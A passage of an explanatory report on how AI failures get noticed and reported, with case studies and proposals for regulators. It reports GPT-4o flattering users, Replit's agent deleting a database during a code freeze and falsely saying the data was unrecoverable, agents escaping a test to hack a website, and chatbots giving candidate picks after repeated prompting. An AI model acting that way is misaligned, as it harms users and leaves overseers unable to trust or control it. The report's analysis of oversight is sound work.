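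The employer can make this comparison only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to, and many employers don't record that. A small employer may also have too few applicants to distinguish bias from luck. With 40 applicants from each group, it would interview about 12 from one and 8 from the other, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in three. The program's developer or a regulator might have to pool the results of many small employers to detect the bias. In real data, they would also have to check whether the groups were equally qualified.

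### What this means for oversight

Many companies ask for a rating as soon as a conversation ends, when the user knows least about the consequences. The customer with the sofa would probably have given the shop's assistant a thumbs up for its 60-day promise, and the shop would have counted her as satisfied until she tried to return the sofa.

Ratings can also affect how a model behaves. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 prompts written to invite answers that would weaken the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and let the preference model choose one. Its choices were about as harmful as the average answer, so in this test, choosing answers by predicted preference didn't clearly make the problem worse, but it didn't correct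 it either. Developers can still get this training wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering.

An oversight body that receives few complaints about flattery, false confidence or unequal treatment has therefore learned very little about how common they are. For advice, asking users again some weeks later, when they know what happened, would help. For decisions about people, the body needs the outcomes for everyone the system assessed, including those who never complained. Li and colleagues found that 48.9% of participants wanted governments and regulators to deal with the harms of generative AI, while 11.6% mentioned users. Giving governments and regulators this role seems sensible for failures that users cannot detect.

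### Whether the users are wrong

People may know about a fault and still decide that the tool is worth using. One participant in Li's survey said that AI was a great tool for many things as long as people remembered that it could make mistakes. Another had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a friend with a nut allergy, because "It could be life and death". Both seem to have weighed the risk quite carefully.

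The programmers who withheld tasks from METR's trial may also have had good reasons. A person can prefer working with AI because it makes a daunting job easier to start, and accept that the job takes longer. Sharma and colleagues agree that relying on AI is not harmful in itself. In their example, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still controls where to go.

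Barnett argues in *Lay Stakeholder Centric Sociotechnical Mechanisms for Addressing the Impacts of Generative AI* that frameworks designed by experts overlook what ordinary people know from their own situation. The delivery driver on Reddit with the impossible deadline had this kind of knowledge. The eight experts in Li's study were qualified to identify the failure mode in a scenario, but not to judge how much a wrong quiz answer should matter to the person running the quiz.

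This reply works best when the user knows about the downside and is the one who bears it. METR's programmers were free to prefer AI, but they were wrong about how much time it saved. People who received flattering advice trusted the model more, so it is doubtful that they recognized the flattery and enjoyed it anyway. The rejected applicants in group B never accepted a trade-off, because the employer chose the program.

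To distinguish mistakes from preferences, researchers could tell users what they missed and ask them to rate the tool again. If users learn that a chatbot sides with whoever is typing and still prefer it, experts should respect that choice. If their ratings fall, the original ratings were a poor measure of what they wanted.

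## Cases in which one group saw what another missed

Experiments can measure how often people overlook a failure, but they seldom show what a company knew at the time or why nobody acted. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 provide some of that detail. In three, the companies have publicly explained at least part of what happened. The fourth is a military strike, and most of the records are secret.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

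On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes in unusual detail what its staff had noticed before the release.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training, which made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers users had liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

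Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in practice | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
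| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. The tests and a user trial gave good results, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the user trial over the testers.

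The testers came closest to noticing the fault first, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A manager has much less reason to delay a release over a report that the model "feels off" than over a report that it encourages people to stop taking their medication.

The trial users had even less chance of identifying the problem. Each saw only their own conversations, and the experiments on flattery found that people tend to rate flattering answers highly. Once the update was public, people could compare answers. The reaction may have changed so quickly because praise that pleases its recipient can look absurd to everyone else. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and gave an example in which the model called its user "divine and chosen".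 This user was responding to OpenAI's first explanation, so the post does not show that users reported the problem before the company did.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say how much of the alarm came from users and how much from its own staff. The faulty version had been in use for several days in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users.

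Attribution best fits this case among the six filters between a failure and a public record, because the testers sensed a problem but did not name it. However, the filters describe what happens after a harm, and the testers spoke up before the release. Their warning reached the people who could act on it, who decided to go ahead anyway. After the release, users could post the answers themselves, so little prevented a public record.

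OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It also admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people now sought it from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier. Better tests of the model alone would not have revealed this change in how people used it.

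### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, was building a web application with Replit's AI agent. The application used a database of business executives' contact details. On 18 July, Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by The Stack that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

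The deletion was hard for Lemkin to miss, but a second failure was easier to overlook. The agent told him that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. In another post, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, had worked after all. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand and never learned that the answer was false.

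Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the company had seen Lemkin's post and that such a deletion "should never be possible". His wording suggests, but does not prove, that Replit learned of the failure from the post. The company's records may have contained both the order to change nothing and the command that deleted the data. But programmers often delete databases on purpose, so a person or program would have had to compare the command with the order to recognise the failure. The developer of the underlying model would have had even more difficulty diagnosing the fault, because part of it lay in how Replit had connected the agent to live data.

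Each source gave a different explanation. Lemkin complained that the agent ignored orders. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database, where programmers try out changes, from the production database, which holds the live data. An article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, warned that people who build software by instructing an AI may overestimate what it can do. These explanations are compatible, since an agent that disobeys an order does far less damage if it cannot reach the live data, and a user who expects mistakes is more likely to keep a separate copy.

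The OECD monitor has an entry for this incident dated 19 July, only a day after Lemkin's post. But OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes an AI-generated explanation that wrongly says the deletion led to "permanent data loss". Accounts also disagree about who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did so manually, while the article quoted on the university blog credits Replit. A researcher counting permanent losses would therefore have to check what happened after the first news reports.

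Besides separating the databases, Replit improved its rollback system and began developing a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing their code, according to Fortune. These changes suggest that the freeze had depended on the agent obeying an instruction, with no technical lock to enforce it. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. Lemkin, a prominent customer who complained in public, had the chief executive's attention within two days. The same complaint from an unknown customer might have stayed in a support queue.

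### Wrong voting information and the developer interface

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI chatbots and search services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as questions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

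The problem reached a wider audience on 2 November, when NPR published McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story and the companies' replies. In one example, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones.

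Outside testers found these errors by checking the answers. Ordinary voters were unlikely to detect them in time, if at all. Someone who trusts a deadline later than the real one learns of the mistake only when it is too late to register, and if she decides not to vote, she may never learn of it.

Anthropic had good information about what people asked. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, concerned elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%. These figures indicate how many people might receive a wrong answer, but they don't measure how many did.

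Earlier in 2026, Anthropic also tested whether its models looked up current information. Two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, and Anthropic concluded that users were getting up-to-date information. But a web search can lead to an unreliable source. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots frequently gave incorrect information, often because they relied on inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated.

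#### Whether the test used the public's version

An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through the API, which lets other companies' software send questions to a model and receive answers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

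Both statements could be true. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* repeats Anthropic's description of a banner on Claude.ai that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Because the banner is separate from the model's answer, the model could give the same wrong deadline on Claude.ai and elsewhere, while the person on Claude.ai also saw a link to a reliable source. Comparing only the answers would miss that difference. The wrong deadline would still be a failure if the person read the answer and ignored the banner.

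For deployers, the objection raises a different problem. Suppose a local newspaper builds an election assistant on Claude through the API. It does not automatically get the Claude.ai banner or the default instructions that Anthropic writes for its own app. It has to provide its own safeguards, and an editor who tried Claude.ai before buying access might not realise that the newspaper's product lacked them. If safeguards cut the error rate from one in three to one in ten, the nonprofit's figure would be far too high for people using Claude.ai. It could still be about right for the newspaper's readers. (The one in ten is only an example, since nobody has published separate rates for the two versions.)

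Meta made a similar objection in 2024, after journalists tested its Llama 2 model on election questions. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a Meta spokesperson said Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use. Meta's own chatbot mostly directed people to state election authorities when given the same questions. But Llama 2's guide for companies building on the model did not mention elections and warned that safeguards could harm the model's performance. Meta's reply defended its consumer product but offered little to people using other companies' products built on Llama 2.

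The changes that followed in 2026 also seem to have centred on the companies' own products. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic had recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice. A newspaper using the API would not automatically get that change, which addressed advice on how to vote rather than wrong deadlines.

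In NPR's test, five chatbots initially declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts four of them produced lists for some of NPR's invented voters. Anthropic answered that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations, and OpenAI said the test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. These are fair points about frequency, but they do not show that the refusals work. The testers could not know how many real voters had pushed a chatbot in the same way, because only the companies had the conversations needed to find out.

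### What Anthropic knew about the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was using a targeting platform that ran Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said this use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

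Whether Claude contributed to the strike has not been established. Stan reports that the Pentagon used the platform to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, but this does not show what part the model played in choosing any one of them.

The case is relevant here only because it shows the developer's position. Amodei could describe the rule under which the military used Claude, but not what Claude did in this instance. Others at Anthropic may have known more, or secrecy may have kept the company from finding out. If an AI system did contribute to the harm, attribution would probably be delayed, because the military holds the records needed to trace the failure. Without those records, nobody outside the military can say whether the model needed to change. The families in Minab knew about the harm immediately but had no way of tracing it to a program.

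### What four cases can and cannot show

A case can show how people looking for failures still miss one. At OpenAI, favourable ratings outweighed doubts that testers could not state precisely. At Replit, an agent's false statement nearly hid the fact that the data was recoverable. A single case can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that developers notice only technical faults. According to OpenAI, some of its testers sensed a change in the model's personality before the public did.

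Individual cases cannot show how often one group sees a problem that another misses. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about the others. Suppose a company releases 50 updates, its testers feel uneasy about ten, and one of those ten goes badly wrong. Anyone who reads only about that one will conclude that managers ignored a clear warning, but the managers will remember nine other warnings that came to nothing. Delaying all ten releases might still have been sensible, but that depends on how harmful delays and bad releases are, which can't be learned from the one case.

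These cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and researchers pick cases in which one group missed a failure that another found. If OpenAI's testers had stopped the update, the public would probably never have heard of it or credited them with catching the failure. Failures that every group missed are absent too. Famous cases therefore make disagreement between the groups look more common than it is, and they cannot show which group misses the most.

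## How oversight can combine the reports

A regulator that read only system cards would learn a great deal about biological weapons and almost nothing about refused refunds. One that read only consumer complaints would miss the rejected job applicants who never suspected a program. To use what all the groups know, an oversight body, such as a regulator or a national safety institute, could work through seven steps:

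1. Collect reports from developers, deployers, users and affected people.
2. Put the reports in one format.
3. Match reports that describe the same failure mode.
4. Estimate how many failure modes nobody has reported.
5. Separate the amount of harm from the amount of use.
6. Decide which failures to deal with first.
7. Return the findings to whoever can act on them.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result considerably.

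### Collecting reports from every group

The oversight body has to decide whether to wait for reports or seek them out. Waiting costs less, but it favours people who know the body exists and have time to write. A shop that quietly refunds 400 euros won't write in, so the body would need the power to ask for the shop's complaint file.

In 2005, British drug regulators let patients across the country report suspected side effects to the Yellow Card Scheme, which already took reports from doctors and pharmacists. Avery and colleagues (2011) compared patients' reports with those from professionals in *Evaluation of Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'*. About a fifth of the reports came from patients. Patients typically listed more reactions per report than professionals did, described them in more detail and more often explained how the reactions had affected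 their lives.

Adding the patients' reports also produced more signals, meaning combinations of a drug and a reaction that appear in reports more often than expected. A signal is only a reason to investigate. The new signals included 47 serious reactions that were not yet in the official information on the drugs. The patients' reports also diluted some signals in the professionals' reports until they disappeared. They added more signals than they removed, but an AI regulator should still analyse each group's reports separately before pooling them.

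AI users have more trouble than patients identifying the product involved. A patient usually has a box with the drug's name on it, but the sofa customer may not know which model answered her, and a job applicant may not know that a program was involved at all.

Before a system has harmed anyone, an oversight body can also ask people what might go wrong. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) tested a way of doing this on five hypothetical systems. The tool listed the people and organisations each system could affect and combined each with 16 kinds of error, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant once or many times. Each combination became a short scenario ending with words like "you may be harmed because". The researchers had 98 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the sentences. They sorted the 4,113 answers into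 more than 50 types of harm.

The table gives the average number of different types of harm per affected person or organisation. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| System | Crowd | GPT-3 | Crowd and GPT-3 together | Types named by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic language in employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Moderating social media | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
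| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Approving loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.6 |

The crowd and GPT-3 found about as many types of harm, but not the same ones. The crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning stereotypes, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and harm to wellbeing. The difference was clear for every system except the hiring one, where it could have been chance.

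Some of the gain from combining the crowd's and GPT-3's answers probably comes from having more answers. The combined set had six per scenario instead of three, and another three from either source would also have added something. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, which might name more of what the crowd named. The more important limit is that the crowd workers only imagined being affected, for example as a rejected applicant, so the method is better for deciding whom to ask, and about what, than for showing that a harm has occurred.

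### Who has to report, and who may

Laws can make some groups report, but the current ones cover few companies or few events. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Who else may come forward | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Providers, and deployers in some cases | Anyone who suspects a breach of the act | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
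| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Providers of the models | Companies that build on the models | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Any member of the public | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Any member of the public | In force from 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and those on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A new regulation gave stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring programs, another 16 months to comply (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to bring in many reports before the end of 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

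The delay also affects what regulators will hear from deployers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that from 2 December 2027 certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to the authorities. Those assessments would show which harms deployers expect, and a regulator could later compare these with the harms people report.

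According to Uuk, the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Its questions suggest that it did not yet have all of this information.

California's law covers "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. Their developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the danger is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections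 in SB 53* lists only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, though the number has probably grown since.

A serious event in 2026 fell outside this definition. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The public, the state and OpenAI all knew about the failure, but the law did not require a report.

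New York's law is similar but has shorter deadlines. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also counts as incidents some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. Illinois has also passed a frontier law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

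In both California and New York, members of the public can report critical safety incidents but not ordinary failures, such as an invented returns policy or a biased hiring program. A New York user would have to judge whether the model took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a figure developers often don't disclose, and whether the event met a definition written for disasters. New York's office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

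### One format, and one rule for matching

A long form gives better data but fewer reports, and California and New York both chose short ones. California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's law requires the same four items. Neither list includes who first noticed the failure, which is the information most needed to compare the groups.

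An oversight body could ask ordinary users only what happened, when, on which website or in which app, and how it harmed them. Its staff could then get the model's name, the conversation log and the number of similar conversations from the deployer. Researchers could fill in the longer flaw-report form that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Each report should also record whether its evidence is an event, a test result or an estimate.

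The wording of the form also affects what people report. When Buçinca and colleagues named a harm in a scenario, such as financial strain, they got more answers about that harm. A form that gives "bias" and "privacy" as examples would probably draw more reports of those problems, so it should ask for the person's own account before listing any categories.

Matching the reports is harder. The three groups would label the sofa case differently, but the body could tell from the dates and the conversation log that their reports describe one event. For reports of different events, it would need a rule, and could match them by what people saw, by the cause or by the repair. Matching by what people saw is the only option when nobody knows the cause, but it groups a returns policy the model invented with an old one the search retrieved, and these need different repairs.

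A workable compromise is to group reports initially by what people saw, then split a group if its reports turn out to have different causes. Software can suggest matches. Two people should judge a sample of them separately, because how often they disagree shows how far to trust the resulting counts. The record should keep the original labels, which show how developers, deployers and affected users each saw the failure.

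### Estimating what nobody has reported

An oversight body could apply capture-recapture to two groups' lists of failure modes. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch has marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

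Suppose developers list 40 failure modes in a product and users list 30, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have named 64 (40 + 30 − 6). The developers found 6 of the users' 30, or one in five. If they also found one in five of all the others, their 40 would be a fifth of the total, which would make the total 200. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use a version by Douglas Chapman:

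*estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (number shared + 1) − 1*

With these numbers, the estimated total is (41 × 31) ÷ 7 − 1, or about 181 failure modes, of which about 117 would remain unreported. The table compares this with the result if the lists shared 12 failure modes.

| Shared | Named so far | Estimated total | Estimated unreported | Approximate 95% range for the total |
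|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 181 | 117 | 80 to 281 |
| 12 | 58 | 97 | 39 | 65 to 129 |

The ranges account only for chance, not for mistakes in matching, which could easily change the figures in one row of the table to those in the other. A strict reader may refuse to match the developers' "states false facts with confidence" with the users' "gave me the wrong deadline", while a lenient one may accept it. Accepting six such matches cuts the estimated number of unreported failure modes by two thirds, without anyone finding or fixing any more of them.

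Looser matching also merges entries within each list. If it reduced the developers' list to 20 and the users' to 15, with 9 shared, the estimate would fall to about 33. This would not contradict the estimate of 181, because the failure modes being counted would be broader. The oversight body should therefore set its matching rules before it counts, and publish the results under both a strict rule and a loose one.

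#### When the groups look in different places

The formula assumes that a failure mode on one list is just as likely as any other to be on the second list. Developers and users break this assumption because they look in different places.

Suppose the product has 100 failure modes. Half show up mainly in logs and tests, and half mainly in what happens to people afterwards. Developers report 35 of the first kind and 5 of the second, while users report 5 of the first and 25 of the second. The lists again have 40 and 30 entries, and would share about 6 by chance. The formula then gives an estimate of 181 failure modes, although the true total is 100.

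Splitting the lists by type of failure helps. If the groups share 4 of the failures in logs and 2 of those that happen to people, the separate estimates are 42 and 51, for a total of 93. But each estimate depends on only a few matches, and the oversight body has to know in advance how to divide the failures.

Failures that everyone notices have the opposite effect. Suppose a product has 200 failure modes, of which 50 are conspicuous. Developers report 35 of the conspicuous ones and 5 others, while users report 25 of the conspicuous ones and 5 others. About 18 failure modes would appear in both groups' reports, and the formula would estimate a total of 66, about a third of the true number. The estimate can also be too low when a viral story leads both groups to look for the same fault.

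Both errors are likely with AI, and they won't reliably cancel out. A third list, from deployers, would let statisticians check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others. Adding lists won't reveal a failure that none of the groups can detect, such as a few points taken off the score of every applicant from one demographic group. The estimate is most useful as a warning against treating the 64 known failure modes as nearly all of them, and putting the figure of 117 in a safety target would be a mistake.

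### Separating harm from exposure

Finding more failure modes does not show which are getting worse. Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone who wants to know should start with a "monitoring question". Their scheme, SORT, builds the question from a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (which harmful event to count) and a timeframe.

Their main example counts the conversations per year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. This wording settles several arguments in advance. For instance, a conversation in which the user mentions suicide counts as exposure, but it counts as harm only if the chatbot responds badly.

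The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, then a range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or the top of their range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate.

The two trends together put the problem into one of four classes.

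| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently | Mitigating: keep watching |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating: protect the people still affected | Receding: carry on with current measures |

#### How two entries swamped the count

The self-harm example shows why reports should be labeled by kind of evidence. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the harms described in matching entries of the AI Incident Database. It counted 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

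Almost all of the increase came from two of the twelve entries for 2025. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment, across several platforms, of chatbot characters that appeared to promote suicide and other harms. The six entries about individual people made no visible difference to the total. OpenAI's statement gave the number of people at risk, not the number to whom a chatbot responded badly, so adding it to the count mixed exposure with harm, which the method is supposed to prevent.

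Mengesha and colleagues used these counts only as a minimum and based their main estimate on OpenAI's figures. They estimated that chatbots had 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots responded badly in 60% of conversations about suicide or self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

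Use grew faster than the number of bad responses, so the problem belongs in the "mitigating" class, even though about 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024. The simulation gave "escalating" a probability of only 10%, but in nearly a third of its runs the trends were too weak to classify.

The whole improvement in this example comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and those tests may have been too lenient. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. A regulator that could demand such figures from every large developer would not have to assume that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

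#### What the method misses

Comparing whole years hides short episodes. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days, so it would barely affect an annual figure. Deliberate harm is also difficult to classify, because attackers do not disclose how often they try. When Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either. This is a considerable gap, because malicious use is prominent in the incident databases.

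The method also can't reveal a new kind of harm, because someone has to name a harm before anyone can ask about it. Weekly monitoring of social media could supply harms to ask about, and so could the failure modes that only one group has reported.

### Setting priorities and sending findings back

The number of reports is a poor guide to priority. In the hiring example, a gap of 100 interviews produced 15 complaints, only 8 of them from the group that lost out. A minor fault, such as a chatbot overusing exclamation marks, could easily attract more. The oversight body could set priorities better by multiplying three estimates: how often the failure happens, how many people are exposed, and how badly it hurts each of them.

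Severity depends on values as much as on evidence, so the main choice is who judges it. One of the nine specialists in responsible AI whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed objected to severity scores for this reason, asking whose values and perspective they would reflect. A panel that includes people who have experienced the harm would be slower than a panel of engineers, but more likely to know how a wrongly refused loan affects a family.

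The four trend classes can inform the ranking but should not decide it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a "concentrating" harm that hurts many people may be more urgent than an "escalating" one that still hurts few. Catastrophic risks need a separate queue, because a biological attack that has never happened would come last in a ranking by past harm.

The findings then have to reach someone who can use them. In the sofa case, the developer could make the model less likely to invent rules, and the shop could add a check and honour the promise. Other shops that use the same model would need a warning. The customer should hear what happened to her report, partly because people who get no answer may not report again.

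The US state laws do little of this. Section 1422 of New York's law lets the office pass reports to other government bodies, but does not require it to warn deployers or reply to the person who reported. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. California must begin issuing similar reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Annual totals would come too late to help a shop whose assistant is inventing rules now.

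The body has to decide how much detail to release and how soon. It can report a false returns policy to every affected deployer the same day, but it should disclose a working method for stealing a model only to the developer until the developer has fixed the weakness. After the repair, the body can ask the same monitoring question again to see whether the rate has fallen.

### Four objections

A system open to everyone could receive more reports than anyone can read. Specialists interviewed by Buçinca and colleagues had the same worry about the researchers' tool, which has people review harms instead of thinking them up. New York deals with the problem by making review of public reports optional, which protects the office's staff but could shut out the groups that notice what developers miss. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the sorting of incident reports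 as a choice California still has to make.

Random sampling would be fairer. Suppose a body receives 10,000 reports a month and can read 500. A failure mode that appears in 1% of the reports has less than a 1% chance of being missed. One that appears in 0.1% has about a 60% chance of being missed, so software should also search all the reports for signs of death, injury or large losses. Other rare failures would have several more chances to turn up in later months.

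*False reports.* Some people will lie, and many more will be mistaken about what a program did. Buçinca and colleagues rejected about 40% of the answers from their crowd workers, who were only filling in stories for pay, as spam or careless work. False reports also inflate the estimate of how many failure modes are missing, because they lengthen one list without adding matches. If 10 of the users' 30 failure modes were false and none of the 10 matched the developers' list, removing them would lower the estimated total from 181 to 122.

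If the oversight body required proof from users, it would exclude most true reports along with most false ones, because the deployer usually holds the log. It can instead accept a report as unconfirmed, ask the deployer for the log, and leave the report out of its estimates until evidence supports it. Developers' reports also need checking. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the EU's strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

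Companies have good reasons not to publish an account of how someone stole a model or used one for help with a weapon. New York exempts all critical safety reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. But a blanket exemption also hides harmless details. Publishing anonymised totals instead may not hide much if only a few companies file reports.

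The body could instead publish each failure mode, the number of reports from each group and the status of the repair, while withholding instructions for causing the failure. It could also publish how much the groups' lists overlap, which outsiders cannot work out if the developers' list is secret.

A company may worry that its report will become evidence against it. The RAISE Act addresses this partly by letting the state seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, though they keep any rights they have under other laws. A company that expects victims to claim much more than the penalty might still risk not reporting.

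Aviation uses a gentler approach. In the United States, pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar system could work for deployers, since most have no duty to report failures and little reason to do so voluntarily. Employees also need protection, because a red-team member or tester may know about a failure that managers would rather not disclose. California's law protects some employees who speak up.

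Such protection could go too far if it left injured people without evidence, so it should cover the report but not the records behind it. The furniture shop could then tell a regulator about its assistant's invented policy without the customer being able to use that report as evidence against the shop. She could still use the chat log to claim her 400 euros.
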